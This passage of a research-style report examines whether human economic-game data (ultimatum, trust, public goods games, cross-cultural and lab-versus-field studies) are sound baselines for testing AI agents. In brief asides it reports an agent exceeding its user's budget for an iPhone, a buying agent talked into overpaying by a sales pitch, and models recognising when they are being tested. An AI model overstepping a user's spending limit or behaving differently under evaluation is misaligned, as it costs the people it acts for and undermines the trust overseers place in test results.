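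Another 1,505 people, in the United States, rated rejections in the ultimatum game. They had no significant objection to a model rejecting an offer on someone's behalf, and considered it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than the same offer from a person. But they found it more acceptable to reject offers of 6 or more out of 10 when a model had made them. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see such offers as unfair to the person the model represents. If so, ChatGPT-4's generosity in the MobLab games could be a flaw in an agent that handles someone else's money.

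Experiments that measured actual rejections have produced conflicting results. Niszczota and Antoniou contrast a 2003 study, in which people reacted more strongly to low offers from people than from computers, with a 2025 study, in which people rejected low offers from an AI more often than those from people. Ratings of what is appropriate cannot be used to determine which result applies to a particular agent.

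### Norms or choices as the standard

A norm and a typical choice can be far apart even when everyone accepts the norm. Niszczota and Antoniou illustrate why with a simple formula, which for the dictator game becomes

satisfaction = money kept − γ × (norm − gift)²

for gifts below the norm. Here γ measures how much a person minds departing from it. With £10 to divide and a norm of £5, the best gift is £5 − 1/(2γ), or nothing if that is negative. A person with γ = 0.5 gives £4, one with γ = 0.25 gives £3 and one with γ = 0.1 gives nothing. All three agree about what is right, but they differ in how much they will pay to do it.

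An agent that copies human choices therefore also copies the choices people make when they give in to temptation. Scoring the agent by the average rating of its choices would avoid rewarding this. Suppose people rate giving nothing at −0.8, giving £3 at −0.2 and giving £5 at 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. If 40% of people give nothing, 30% give £3 and 30% give £5, the average rating of their choices is −0.11. An agent that always gives £5 scores 0.9, although it does not match the human distribution.

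People's ratings of what is appropriate are a better standard than their behavior for an agent that divides a shared budget or settles a dispute, since such an agent has no reason to keep everything just because many people do. The ratings should come from people who know that a machine is deciding, because people judge the same gift differently when a person decides. Researchers can also compare norms directly with a model's judgments. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, examined the norms that 21 models apply when they judge fictitious decisions in social dilemmas.

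Norms are a poor standard for evaluating AI agents that simulate people or bargain with them, because approval ratings do not show how often people act selfishly or which offers they accept. Some decisions also lack a clear norm. Earlier research had found none for responders in the ultimatum game, so Niszczota and Antoniou did not look for a single most appropriate response to offers.

### When the old records still apply

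The old records remain the right target for simulations in which people interact only with one another. The Bonn result is still a reason to check them against new data, because people who now suspect others of using AI may contribute less than people did twenty years ago.

For an agent that people know is a machine, data from games between humans are more reliable for some decisions than for others. The smallest offer people accepted changed by only 0.05 out of 10 when ChatGPT made the offer, so data on rejections are probably still a reasonable guide to a single ultimatum offer. Data on trust and cooperation in games played once are less reliable, because those rates fell by 6 to 12 percentage points. They may still lead to the right decision. For example, sending money in the trust game remained profitable, but an agent relying on them would have overestimated the profit.

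New baselines are most needed when an agent talks to people or meets them repeatedly, because its behavior shapes theirs. They require fairly large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 230 people in each of two groups if trust drops from 74 to 62%, and about 800 in each if cooperation drops from 56 to 49%. The test should use the actual agent, tell people what they would be told in practice, and pay the agent's earnings to whoever would actually receive them. Since people cooperated at very different rates with agents that differed only in their instructions, a new version of the agent may need a new test.

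## Differences between societies

Researchers who collect new baselines must also choose where to do so. Much of the human data described so far comes from students in wealthy countries, and even MobLab's international records come mostly from American classes. An agent that matches these players may behave very differently from people elsewhere. The size of the error depends on the game and on which societies a researcher compares.

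### Fifteen small-scale societies

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich reported that the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, offered far less in the ultimatum game than students did and almost never rejected an offer. The result was surprising because earlier experiments with students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo had shown only small differences between countries.

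To find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception, 12 field researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, groups that live by foraging, herding or small farming. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gives the full results, following a short report in 2001. The researchers adapted the game for people who could not read, and most of them checked that each player understood it. Each of the 564 pairs played once, for stakes of at least a day's wages, and players did not learn who their partners were.

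The table shows nine of the societies.

| Society | Pairs | Average offer | Offers rejected | Offers of 20% or less rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 19 | 58% | 4 of 20* | 3 of 8* |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma, Kenya | 56 | 44% | 2 of 56 | – |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 30 | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 25 | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
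| Tsimane, Bolivia | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 15 | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

*In Lamalera, the researcher showed responders invented offers.

No society played as the textbook theory predicts, because proposers did not commonly make the smallest possible offer in any of them. But in about half of the societies, responders accepted nearly every offer, roughly as the theory predicts and unlike student responders.

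The Au and Gnau rejected offers above half nearly as often as offers below half. Because acceptance did not rise with the amount, Henrich and colleagues could not calculate the most profitable offer for these two groups. They suggest that the rejections are linked to local gift-giving customs. In these villages, accepting a gift creates a strong obligation to repay it, possibly at a bad time or with political support, so people often refuse large gifts they did not ask for. An agent that had learned from student data that a higher offer is always safer would be wrong about these groups.

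### Markets, cooperation and comparability

Two features of daily life explain 47% of the variation in average offers between the societies. One is how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperating with others outside the immediate family. The other combines the importance of markets, the size of settlements and the complexity of political life. Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies on both and fitted this equation:

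average offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation rank + 1.2 × market rank

The whale hunters of Lamalera, who need large crews, have ranks of 7 and 9, so the equation predicts an offer of about 52%. The Machiguenga, whose families are almost self-sufficient, have ranks of 1 and 4.5, so it predicts about 34%. The actual average offers were 58% and 26%.

The ranks are subjective, because the field researchers assigned them by standing in a line, comparing the society they had studied with those of the researchers next to them, and swapping places until nobody needed to move. The data also cannot establish whether markets make people offer more or some third factor affects both. Within societies, a person's wage work, wealth and education rarely predicted their offer, so the equation can't be used to predict an individual's offer.

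A more serious objection is that the experiments differed. Some researchers told players that the money belonged to the pair, and others said it belonged to the proposer. Some gathered everyone in one place, and others went from house to house. The researcher working with the Aché compared the game to sharing meat. Some samples were also very small, with ten pairs each among the Kazakhs and Torguuds of Mongolia.

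Henrich and colleagues reply that large differences remained when the researcher and the procedure stayed the same. With the same instructions, the Machiguenga offered an average of 26%, the Mapuche of Chile 34% and graduate students in Los Angeles 48%. They concede that they cannot entirely rule out an effect of the researchers or their procedures. There is therefore strong evidence that societies differ, but weaker evidence for the exact average in any one society.

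A second phase of the project brought the total to 23 societies. Market integration and belonging to a world religion were both associated with higher offers, the former as in the first phase. In a later essay, Henrich warns against interpreting low offers and few rejections as selfishness. The games measure how people treat anonymous strangers when cash is involved, and people who keep the money may be putting their families and neighbors first.

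### Cities where people punish generosity

Societies also differ in how they use punishment. In the Zurich experiments described earlier, students mainly punished free-riders, and contributions rose. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods games played by comparable groups in 16 cities around the world. People in some cities punished only low contributors, while those in others punished high contributors just as much.

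Researchers call this antisocial punishment. Andrews defines it in *Who punishes?* as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did. In some of the 16 groups, it was strong enough to cancel punishment's benefit to cooperation. It was more common in countries where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

Punishment gives players no financial reason to contribute if contributors lose as much to it as free-riders do. With the usual payoffs, a player who contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 20 × 0.6 = 12 tokens. If punishment takes 15 tokens from free-riders and none from full contributors, contributing fully leaves a player 3 tokens better off. If it takes 15 from both, free-riding is again better by 12 tokens, as it would be without punishment, and everyone is poorer.

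The choice of city can therefore determine whether a model passes a test. Teo's human baseline came from St. Gallen, one of the 16 groups, where punishment worked well. The small models' failure to respond to punishment looked unusual compared with people there, but it would have looked normal compared with people in a city where punishment had no benefit.

The match would still have been poor. Antisocial punishment among people can be a form of retaliation, but the models' punishment in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment they had received in the previous round. Whether they targeted high or low contributors also changed with model size and prompt wording. Herrmann and colleagues put their data online in 2017, so researchers could test models against all 16 groups, although newer models may have been trained on the results.

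The rules of the game can matter as much as the place. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. Whether punishment worked better in longer games depended on whether players could communicate. A model tested against one city's data therefore has to play under the same rules as the players in that city.

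### Where the differences are small

The pooled ultimatum data of Oosterbeek and colleagues, mainly from students, show much less variation. Responders behaved differently in different parts of the world, but proposers did not. With one exception, the standard measures of national culture did not explain the differences among responders.

Culture plays a larger role in other pooled data. Marini and Ulivieri (2024) examined several tasks, including the dictator game, in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*. After controlling for a country's economic development and cultural diversity, they found that its individualism predicted the results.

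An agent that offers about 40%, as students usually do, may be close to the student average in many countries without having learned anything about those countries. Testing it on student offers would not reveal this. Data on rejections, antisocial punishment and small-scale societies provide a harder test because human behavior varies more in these data.

### Models in the role of villagers

Few studies have tested whether models reproduce these differences in games. In the most direct comparison, *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) had GPT-3.5, an old model, play as a member of each of six small-scale societies. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They searched the web for each society, had GPT-4 write a cultural profile from the results and put the profile in the prompt. They then asked the model whether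 it would make or accept each offer from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points, and asked 100 times per offer.

The table compares the agents' answers with the human results for the five societies that had already played the game. The agents' average offer is only a rough summary, with every "yes" from a proposer counted as one offer.

| Society | People: average offer | Agents: average offer | People: all offers rejected | Agents: equal splits rejected |
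|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 48% | 55% | 0% | 39% |
| Orma | 44% | 58% | 4% | 46% |
| Tsimane | 37% | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Hadza | 33% | 55% | 24% | 17% |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 57% | 5% | 43% |

The agents' averages differ by at most 4 percentage points, while the human averages differ by up to 22. The agents playing the Machiguenga agreed to offer 60% in 75 of 100 attempts and 20% in only seven. Among the real Machiguenga, 72% of offers were 15% or 25%.

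González Bonorino and colleagues conclude that the agents qualitatively resemble people. Their best evidence is that the Hadza agents rejected low offers more often than the Machiguenga agents did, which matches the difference between the two peoples. They suggest that the agents' high rejection rates might reflect the spread of markets since the original fieldwork, but that can't explain why the Aché agents also rejected offers of the entire sum in 31 of 100 attempts. More likely, the model misinterpreted the question or applied a fairness rule without regard to who benefits.

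The sixth society, the Yanomami of the Amazon, could provide a better test because it had no published results. The agents rarely agreed to any offer as proposers and rejected most low offers as responders. If researchers ran the game with the Yanomami, they could check this forecast without worrying that the results were in the model's training data.

Naming a person's city does not seem to be enough for models to reproduce decisions about risk either. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of people who had chosen between lotteries in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Both models chose more cautiously than the people they imitated. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, Chinese prompts gave worse predictions than English ones.

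The best evidence on recent models comes from a study of social norms rather than games. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses ratings of 150 everyday situations by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. In the study, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating.

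On average, the models' estimates varied about half as much between societies as the real ratings did, or slightly less. The models were also poor at identifying which societies approved more of a given behavior, with an average correlation with the human ratings of only 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behavior such as talking or reading a newspaper. The GPT-3.5 agents also made societies too similar, so newer models may well have the same fault in games, but this would need to be tested.

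### Prompts in other languages

A simpler approach is to give the model the game in the local language. Several studies have found that this changes how models play:

- In a ten-round public goods game, Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT models stopped cooperating sooner in Vietnamese than in English, according to *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025).
- *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) compares ultimatum games in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. In one version, the second player's earnings in Gujarati differed significantly from those in English and Hindi, but the first player's earnings did not differ significantly between any of the languages.
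- In a prisoner's dilemma in Arabic, English and Vietnamese, the effect of letting the players talk depended on the model. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that it generally made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative and GPT-4o slightly less so.

In these games, models played other models. A difference between languages is evidence of cultural knowledge only if speakers of those languages differ in the same way when they play the same game. Translation can also change the meaning of a prompt. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports large differences in cooperation but does not attribute them to language or culture, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts also described the player's objective differently.

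Eriksson and colleagues compared the models' estimates with human ratings. Prompts in local languages made the estimates slightly more accurate and somewhat more varied, but still not varied enough. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide an especially clean test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic, and using a language that many countries share does not identify which country the researcher means.

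### Two populations and one average

Pooling data from different societies can produce a baseline that describes none of them. Suppose people in two invented towns, Easton and Weston, play the ultimatum game with $100. In Easton, 80% of proposers offer $50 and 20% offer $40, for an average of $48. In Weston, 80% offer $20 and 20% offer $30, for an average of $22. With equal numbers from each town, the pooled average is $35.

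An agent that always offers $35 matches this average, although nobody in either town makes that offer. Its Wasserstein distance from the choices in each town is $13. An agent that copies the pooled distribution perfectly has a distance of zero from the pooled data, but it is still $13 from each town.

The error becomes expensive when the agent bargains. Suppose everyone in Easton rejects offers below $40, while everyone in Weston accepts $10 or more. The table shows what the agent would earn.

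| Agent's offer | In Easton | In Weston | Average if half the deals are in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | $90 | $45.00 |
| $35 | $0 | $65 | $32.50 |
| $40 | $60 | $60 | $60.00 |

The offer that matches the pooled average earns the least overall because it is too low for anyone in Easton to accept and higher than necessary in Weston.

The pooled average also depends on who took part. If 90% of the data came from Easton, the average would be about $45, even if most of the agent's users lived in Weston. Data from many countries can therefore still mainly reflect one of them.

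Averages can hide differences in real data too. In the public goods games that Henrich and colleagues report, the Tsimane contributed 54% on average, within the usual range for students. But only 5% of the Tsimane contributed nothing and only 1.5% contributed everything. Among students at the University of Michigan, who played a slightly different version, 33% contributed nothing and 26% contributed everything.

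### Whose behavior to use

An agent that stands in for people or forecasts their choices should be tested on data from those people. For Bolivian villagers, the data should ideally come from several villages, because among the Tsimane of Bolivia, a player's home village predicted offers better than the village's distance from the nearest market town did.

When an agent bargains for a client, both the client's society and the other side's can matter. In the games in Ecuador, the researcher paired Quichua and Achuar players at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same mix of responders, but the Quichua offered 25% on average and the Achuar 43%.

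An agent that only maximized its earnings would make the same offer for a client from either group, because its earnings depend on what responders accept. Its developers should therefore test it on data from the responders' population. If an agent is meant to treat others the way its client would, it has to offer about 18 percentage points more for a typical Achuar client than for a typical client from the other group, so its developers need data from the client's population.

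Developers often don't know whom their agent will deal with. They can use a mixture of populations, weighted by how often they expect the agent to meet each one, and publish the weights. The best offer can depend on these weights. In the invented example, offering $10 earns more on average than offering $40 only if more than two thirds of the deals are in Weston. Developers should also report the results for each population separately, because the average could be good even if every deal in Easton fails.

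When a prompt doesn't name a society, a model's answers may still reflect one in particular. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models for ratings without naming a society. Three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was the second closest. But the answers were not especially close to Americans' actual ratings, so answers to such prompts are not a reliable substitute for American data either.

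Even data from a well-chosen population predict an individual's behavior poorly. Across the 15 societies, group membership explained only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. Groups within a society can also differ. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40% on average, compared with 27% in the smaller camps, although people often moved between camps. An agent can usually predict a person's behavior better from their responses to earlier offers than from their nationality.

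Using nationality also raises a question of fairness, since the agent would offer some people less because of where they come from. A company can require the agent to make everyone the same offer. In the example, offering $40 in both towns would cost the company $30 per deal in Weston compared with the most profitable offer there, and the other person would receive that money.

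## From the laboratory to the field

Data from suitable participants may still not show how people behave outside the experiment. Nearly everyone in the games described so far played by fixed rules and knew that somebody was recording their choices. Economists have argued for two decades about the external validity of such data, meaning how far a finding holds for other people, settings, stakes and times. Evaluating an AI agent with these games raises the same question and a second one about whether the agent behaves the same way in a game as it does at work.

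### Why people may behave differently in a laboratory

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, start from a simple model in which people care about money and about doing the right thing:

satisfaction = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action, v is the amount at stake, n is the strength of the social norm against the action and s is the degree of scrutiny. W is the value of the money, and M is the moral cost or benefit. Suppose a person can keep $10 or share it equally, so keeping it all gains them $5. If the moral cost of keeping it all is equivalent to losing $3 in private and $7 in front of an observer, the person keeps the money in private and shares it when observed, even though their preferences are the same.

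People in laboratory experiments are under unusually close scrutiny. In a 1994 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, 46% of dictators gave away at least $3 of their $10 under ordinary conditions. When even the experimenters could not tell who had given what, only 16% did. Levitt and List note that two other studies cast doubt on this result.

Selection can make laboratory subjects either more or less cooperative than people in the field. Students who volunteer for experiments may be especially eager to please a researcher, while markets attract people who are good at making money. But when Fehr and List had chief executives in Costa Rica play the trust game, the executives trusted more and repaid more than students did.

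Laboratory experiments also limit what people can do and for how long. Many people who share money in a dictator game would pay to avoid playing it at all, much as some passersby cross the street to avoid a beggar. In a field experiment by Gneezy and List, workers whose employer gave them extra pay as a gift worked harder than others for the first few hours and no harder after that. A one-hour experiment would have shown only the initial increase in effort.

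Stakes also affect behavior, as the Indian ultimatum experiment showed. But Levitt and List do not claim that people are always more selfish outside the laboratory. Most games pair anonymous strangers who cannot talk, so the games may understate how generous people are to friends and relatives, or when they appear on television.

### Baseball cards in the laboratory and at the show

The best-known case is *The Behavioralist Meets the Market* (List, working paper 2005, final version 2006), which compares sports-card dealers in a laboratory with dealers at their own tables. The experiment builds on the gift exchange game, in which a buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses the quality. Better quality costs the seller more, so a selfish seller delivers the lowest quality whatever the price.

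List first ran the game in a room next to a card show, with dealers as sellers and collectors as buyers. Sellers gave better quality to buyers who offered more, as students usually do. List then replaced the imaginary goods with a real baseball card from 1990. Small differences in the card's condition greatly affect its price, but an untrained buyer can hardly see them. Buyers offered either $20 for a grade 9 card or $65 for a grade 10 card, the highest grade. A professional grading company later examined every card.

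Thirty dealers sold cards in the laboratory. Another 50 observations at each price came from the floor of the show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment.

| | Laboratory | Show floor |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade for $20 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Average grade for $65 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Average value of a card bought for $20 | $19.73 | about $8 |
| Average value of a card bought for $65 | $41.33 | about $20 |
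| Dealers' claims about quality that held up | 10 of 10 | 15 of 53 |

For the same money, dealers delivered cards about one grade worse on the show floor than in the laboratory. Raising the offer from $20 to $65 bought roughly one extra grade in both places. The laboratory results therefore overstated the level of quality but were about right on how much the grade rose with the price. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013) draw this distinction more generally in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, arguing that laboratory experiments are good at showing the direction of an effect but poor at supplying precise estimates.

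Even where the effect persisted in the field, its cause seems to have changed. Local dealers, who could expect to see their customers again, supplied goods about 1.5 grades better when offered the higher price. Dealers from outside the area did not improve quality significantly, although the two groups had behaved alike in the laboratory.

Sports tickets provided a further test, because no company graded them until 2003. Before then, both local and non-local dealers gave the same quality for $10 as for $30. Once a company announced that it would start grading, local dealers began giving better tickets for higher offers, but non-local dealers did not. List concludes that dealers were mostly protecting their reputations, a motive that applies only when buyers can check what they bought.

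The result for non-local dealers is based on 30 card purchases from 15 dealers, so its exact size is uncertain. Selection may also explain part of the gap. Dealers who refused to join the laboratory experiment were less generous on the show floor than those who agreed, though the difference was not significant.

### Camerer's defense of the laboratory

Kremer (2024) recounts in *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* that readers took this work as a criticism of laboratory experiments, and that the economist Colin Camerer defended the method. His reply, *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*, is a chapter in the *Handbook of experimental economic methodology*.

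Camerer argues that most experiments are meant to test a general principle, not to forecast behavior in a particular market. Experimenters can also change the features that Levitt and List criticize by raising the stakes, recruiting professionals or making choices anonymous. Camerer's evidence comes from studies that compare laboratory and field directly. In one, fishermen in Brazil who cooperated more in games also used equipment that let more young animals escape. Among studies designed to match the laboratory task to the field, Camerer found no replicated case in which the main laboratory and field results disagreed.

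The card data give Camerer some support, because the laboratory market closely resembled the real one and the price effect was similar in both. But the condition that the laboratory closely match the field is a serious restriction for AI evaluation, because researchers usually score agents on standard games whose designers deliberately removed the context, and no ordinary transaction closely matches a dictator game.

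Skills from the field may also fail to transfer to the laboratory. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that professional soccer players play almost perfectly in laboratory games that reward unpredictability. *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* later tested students, bridge professionals, poker professionals and American soccer professionals, and found little sign that real-world experience carried over to such games. A poor score in an abstract game is therefore weak evidence that a player, human or artificial, would do badly in a familiar task.

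### How well games predict what individuals do

List compared groups, but a stricter test is whether the individuals who are generous in a game are also generous elsewhere. Benz and Meier found some correlation between donations in a laboratory and donations outside it, but students who had never given to the charities still gave them 60% of their money in the experiment.

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015 working paper; revised version published in 2019) sorts 26 earlier studies that tested for a link between behavior in a game and behavior in the field. Seven found a significant link, five found none and 14 had mixed results. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez suspect that the true balance is less favorable, because journals prefer positive results and researchers can easily explain away a failure by saying that the game and the field task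 were too different.

Most of those studies compared one game with one behavior. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez instead had the same people attend three sessions within a week:

- **First day:** Participants reported how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings.
- **Second day:** They played seven games once each, for up to £10 or more. These were two versions each of the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and one public goods game.
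- **Third day:** They did an unrelated task. As they left, each met one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help somebody.

The games did not significantly explain behavior in any of the staged situations or the good deeds that participants reported.

This is discouraging, but a single act is a very noisy measure of a person's character. Somebody who is usually helpful may be late for a train. Statisticians describe the effect of such noise with the formula

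observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure)

A measure has a reliability of 1 if it has no random error and 0 if it is all error. Suppose the true correlation between generosity in games and in life is 0.5, the game has a reliability of 0.5 and one staged encounter has a reliability of 0.2. The observed correlation is then 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.16. A study could easily miss a correlation that small even though the underlying traits are clearly related.

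The small number is the relevant one for a forecaster, though. In this example, an agent given customers' earlier choices in the dictator game could explain less than 3% of the variation in whether they help on a single occasion.

### From people to people, and from agent to agent

A researcher who uses economic games to evaluate an AI agent may have to make two inferences. The first is from how people behave in the laboratory to how they behave in ordinary life, and Camerer disagrees with Levitt and List about it. The second is from how an agent plays a laboratory game to how it behaves in use. Human evidence cannot settle the second inference, because an agent's behavior may change between settings for reasons that do not apply to people.

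Some of those reasons resemble the human ones. People know when they are in an experiment, and models can often recognize one too. Both models that Liu and colleagues asked about the trust game usually recognized it. The context also differs, since an agent in a game receives a page of rules, while an agent in use may have a long conversation, a set of tools and a seller's sales pitch to process. Games also restrict the options. The agent that exceeded its user's budget for an iPhone could not have made that mistake in an ultimatum game, where nobody can offer more than the sum being divided.

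Not every purpose requires both inferences. An economist who uses simulated players to forecast another laboratory game needs neither. A developer who wants an agent to split shared costs equally, regardless of how people split them, only needs to know that the agent will still do so when deployed.

An agent that buys from people needs both, as List's figures show. Suppose a developer tests a buying agent in the laboratory market. The agent offers $20 and receives a card worth $19.73 on average, so it roughly breaks even. The table shows its average result per card if the sellers, the agent or both behave differently after deployment.

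| | Sellers act as in the laboratory | Sellers act as on the show floor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent offers $20, as in the test | −$0.27 | about −$12 |
| A sales pitch persuades it to offer $65 | −$23.67 | about −$45 |

Testing the agent on more laboratory data would not reveal either problem. Records of real sales would show how sellers behave, but only a trial with real sales pitches would show how the agent responds to them.

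*Field Experiments*, a 2007 article by List, argues that for many laboratory games a realistic environment matters more than a representative sample of people. The card dealers, for example, behaved differently in two rooms of the same building. A company with a limited budget may therefore learn more from watching a few dozen real purchases than from having thousands of its customers play a trust game, although differences between societies limit how far the findings apply elsewhere.

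### The same models on a survey, games and job choices

Researchers can examine transfer by scoring the same models against human data from several settings. In November 2026, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona did this with eight language models and ten decision models, a new type of system (*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*).

A decision model takes a description of a situation, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer in one step. A language model writes one answer at a time, so a researcher has to ask it repeatedly to see how its choices vary. Decision models cannot reason at length, but they are much cheaper. Saxena and colleagues estimate that 500,000 simulated business decisions would cost about $3 with the cheapest of the leading decision models and about $585 with Gemini 4 Argon.

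They compared the models with people in three settings:

- **Spending survey:** A thousand American households had said what they would do if their income rose or fell by 10%. They chose from seven answers, such as spending some of the extra money and saving the rest.
- **MobLab games:** Students had played five games with seven roles between them. Saxena and colleagues grouped the amounts into ten ranges.
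- **Job choice:** In a field experiment that Mas and Pallais published in 2017, applicants to a call center chose between two jobs with the same duties. One was a standard office job. The other differed in its hours or allowed work from home, and the gap in pay varied between applicants.

The survey records what people say they would do, and the games record choices in an artificial setting. The job experiment is the closest to ordinary life because the applicants were looking for work.

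The four leading decision models matched the spread of human answers better than the language models in all three settings. In the games, they had a smaller Wasserstein distance in 79 of 80 comparisons. But the language models made the most common human choices more often and scored 5 to 29 percentage points higher on the behavioral Turing test. In the survey, neither type was consistently better on the Turing test.

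The best decision model predicted the games only slightly better than a forecast that ignored the rules and gave all ten ranges the same probability. The improvement was 2.4% of the range, or $2.40 in a game about $100, and the popular model Jev did worse than the uniform forecast. Much of the decision models' advantage over language models therefore comes simply from spreading out their answers.

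The job choices are better evidence, because they show whether a model responds to a change in pay. People differ in how much pay they would give up to work from home, so the share who choose that option falls gradually as its pay drops. The leading decision models reproduced this gradual change. The language models mostly switched from one job to the other at a certain wage, as if all applicants had the same preferences. The best decision model differed from the human curves by an average of $1.14 an hour, and the best language model by $1.55.

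How well a language model did in the games was a poor predictor of how well it did on the job choices. Saxena and colleagues ran nine set-ups in all three settings, and the table ranks five of them by how closely they matched the human distribution.

| | Games | Spending survey | Job choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 1st | 5th | 9th |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2nd | 7th | 2nd |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3rd | 1st (tied) | 3rd (tied) |
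| Gemini 4 Argon | 5th | 1st (tied) | 7th |
| GPT-6 Sol | 7th | 6th | 1st |

Across all nine set-ups, the correlation between the rankings for games and for job choice is 0.02. With only nine set-ups, leaving out Luna alone would raise the correlation to about 0.46. Still, an economist who had used the games to choose a language model for a labor-market study would have picked the one that ranked last of the nine for job choice.

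All three datasets were public before the models were trained, so the models may have matched them partly from memory. The comparison tests whether the models' similarity to people carries over from games to a real labor market. Because the models only answered questions about a choice in every setting, the comparison doesn't test whether an agent would act on its answers.

### Whether careless choices belong in the human baseline

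Mas and Pallais estimated that 25 to 30% of the applicants were not paying attention and chose at random. The evidence was that some applicants picked the less flexible job even when it paid $5 an hour less. Random choosers pick the better job half the time, so the visible mistakes reveal only half of them. If α is the share who visibly choose wrongly, the share who choose job A is

share choosing A = α + (1 − 2α) × share of attentive applicants who prefer A

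If 28% of applicants are inattentive, α is 0.14. Even if every attentive applicant prefers job A, only 86% of all applicants (0.14 + 0.72) choose it.

No useful model reproduced this rate of inattention. Doubling the visible mistakes gives an inattentive share of about 10% for Mammoth (one of the leading decision models), about 4% for D1 Ultra, and zero for Jev and all the language models. Only Laya had a high rate, and it answered almost at random whatever the pay. Saxena and colleagues removed the estimated inattention before comparing the curves, so the distances between them do not penalize models for being too careful.

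That correction is right for estimating how much people value flexible work, because random clicks don't reflect their preferences, but it is wrong for an employer who wants to know how many applicants will select each job on this form. If 86% choose the better job and a model predicts 100%, the employer would plan for too few people in the other one.

Adding random answers to a model until it matches the 28% would correct the total but would not simulate careless people well, because inattention depends on the form as well as the applicant. If the employer made the pay difference more prominent, fewer people would presumably miss it, but the model's fixed share of random answers would not change. Researchers who want to include inattention therefore need human data on what changes it.

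The same question arises for the MobLab games, where some of the spread in the mostly unpaid students' choices may come from haste or confusion. A model that reproduces the entire spread also reproduces any such mistakes, while a model that omits them will seem to vary too little. Scoring the model against all players, and again against only those who passed a comprehension check, would show how much of the difference between model and players comes from careless play. An agent that fills in the form for an applicant should read it carefully rather than imitate careless applicants.

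### Following agents from games into real tasks

To test whether games predict how an agent behaves in the field, researchers would have to observe the same agents in both settings. They could start with ultimatum and trust games, then give each agent a real budget and have it buy used goods from people who have agreed to take part. Before the purchases, the researchers would register a forecast of each agent's behavior, such as how much it will offer and whether it will keep its promises.

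Such a study needs many different agents. It would need about 30 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between behavior in the game and behavior in the purchase, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Ten agents made by giving the same model different prompts would count as fewer than ten, because they are likely to behave similarly. But researchers can run each agent through the same purchase a hundred times, erasing its memory each time. This removes most of the noise found in data on people who are observed in a single staged encounter.

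The design should also vary one feature in both settings. List's comparison of local and non-local dealers suggests varying whether the two sides will deal with each other again. An agent might offer less in real purchases than in games but raise its offers by the same amount in both when it expects repeat business. Its games would then be a good guide to how a long-term contract would change the prices it pays, even though they would predict the prices themselves poorly.

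If people played the same games and made the same purchases, the study would test both inferences at once. The forecasts should have to beat a simple baseline that predicts average behavior for every agent, without using the game results. If they don't, developers would do better to spend their testing budget on trial purchases.
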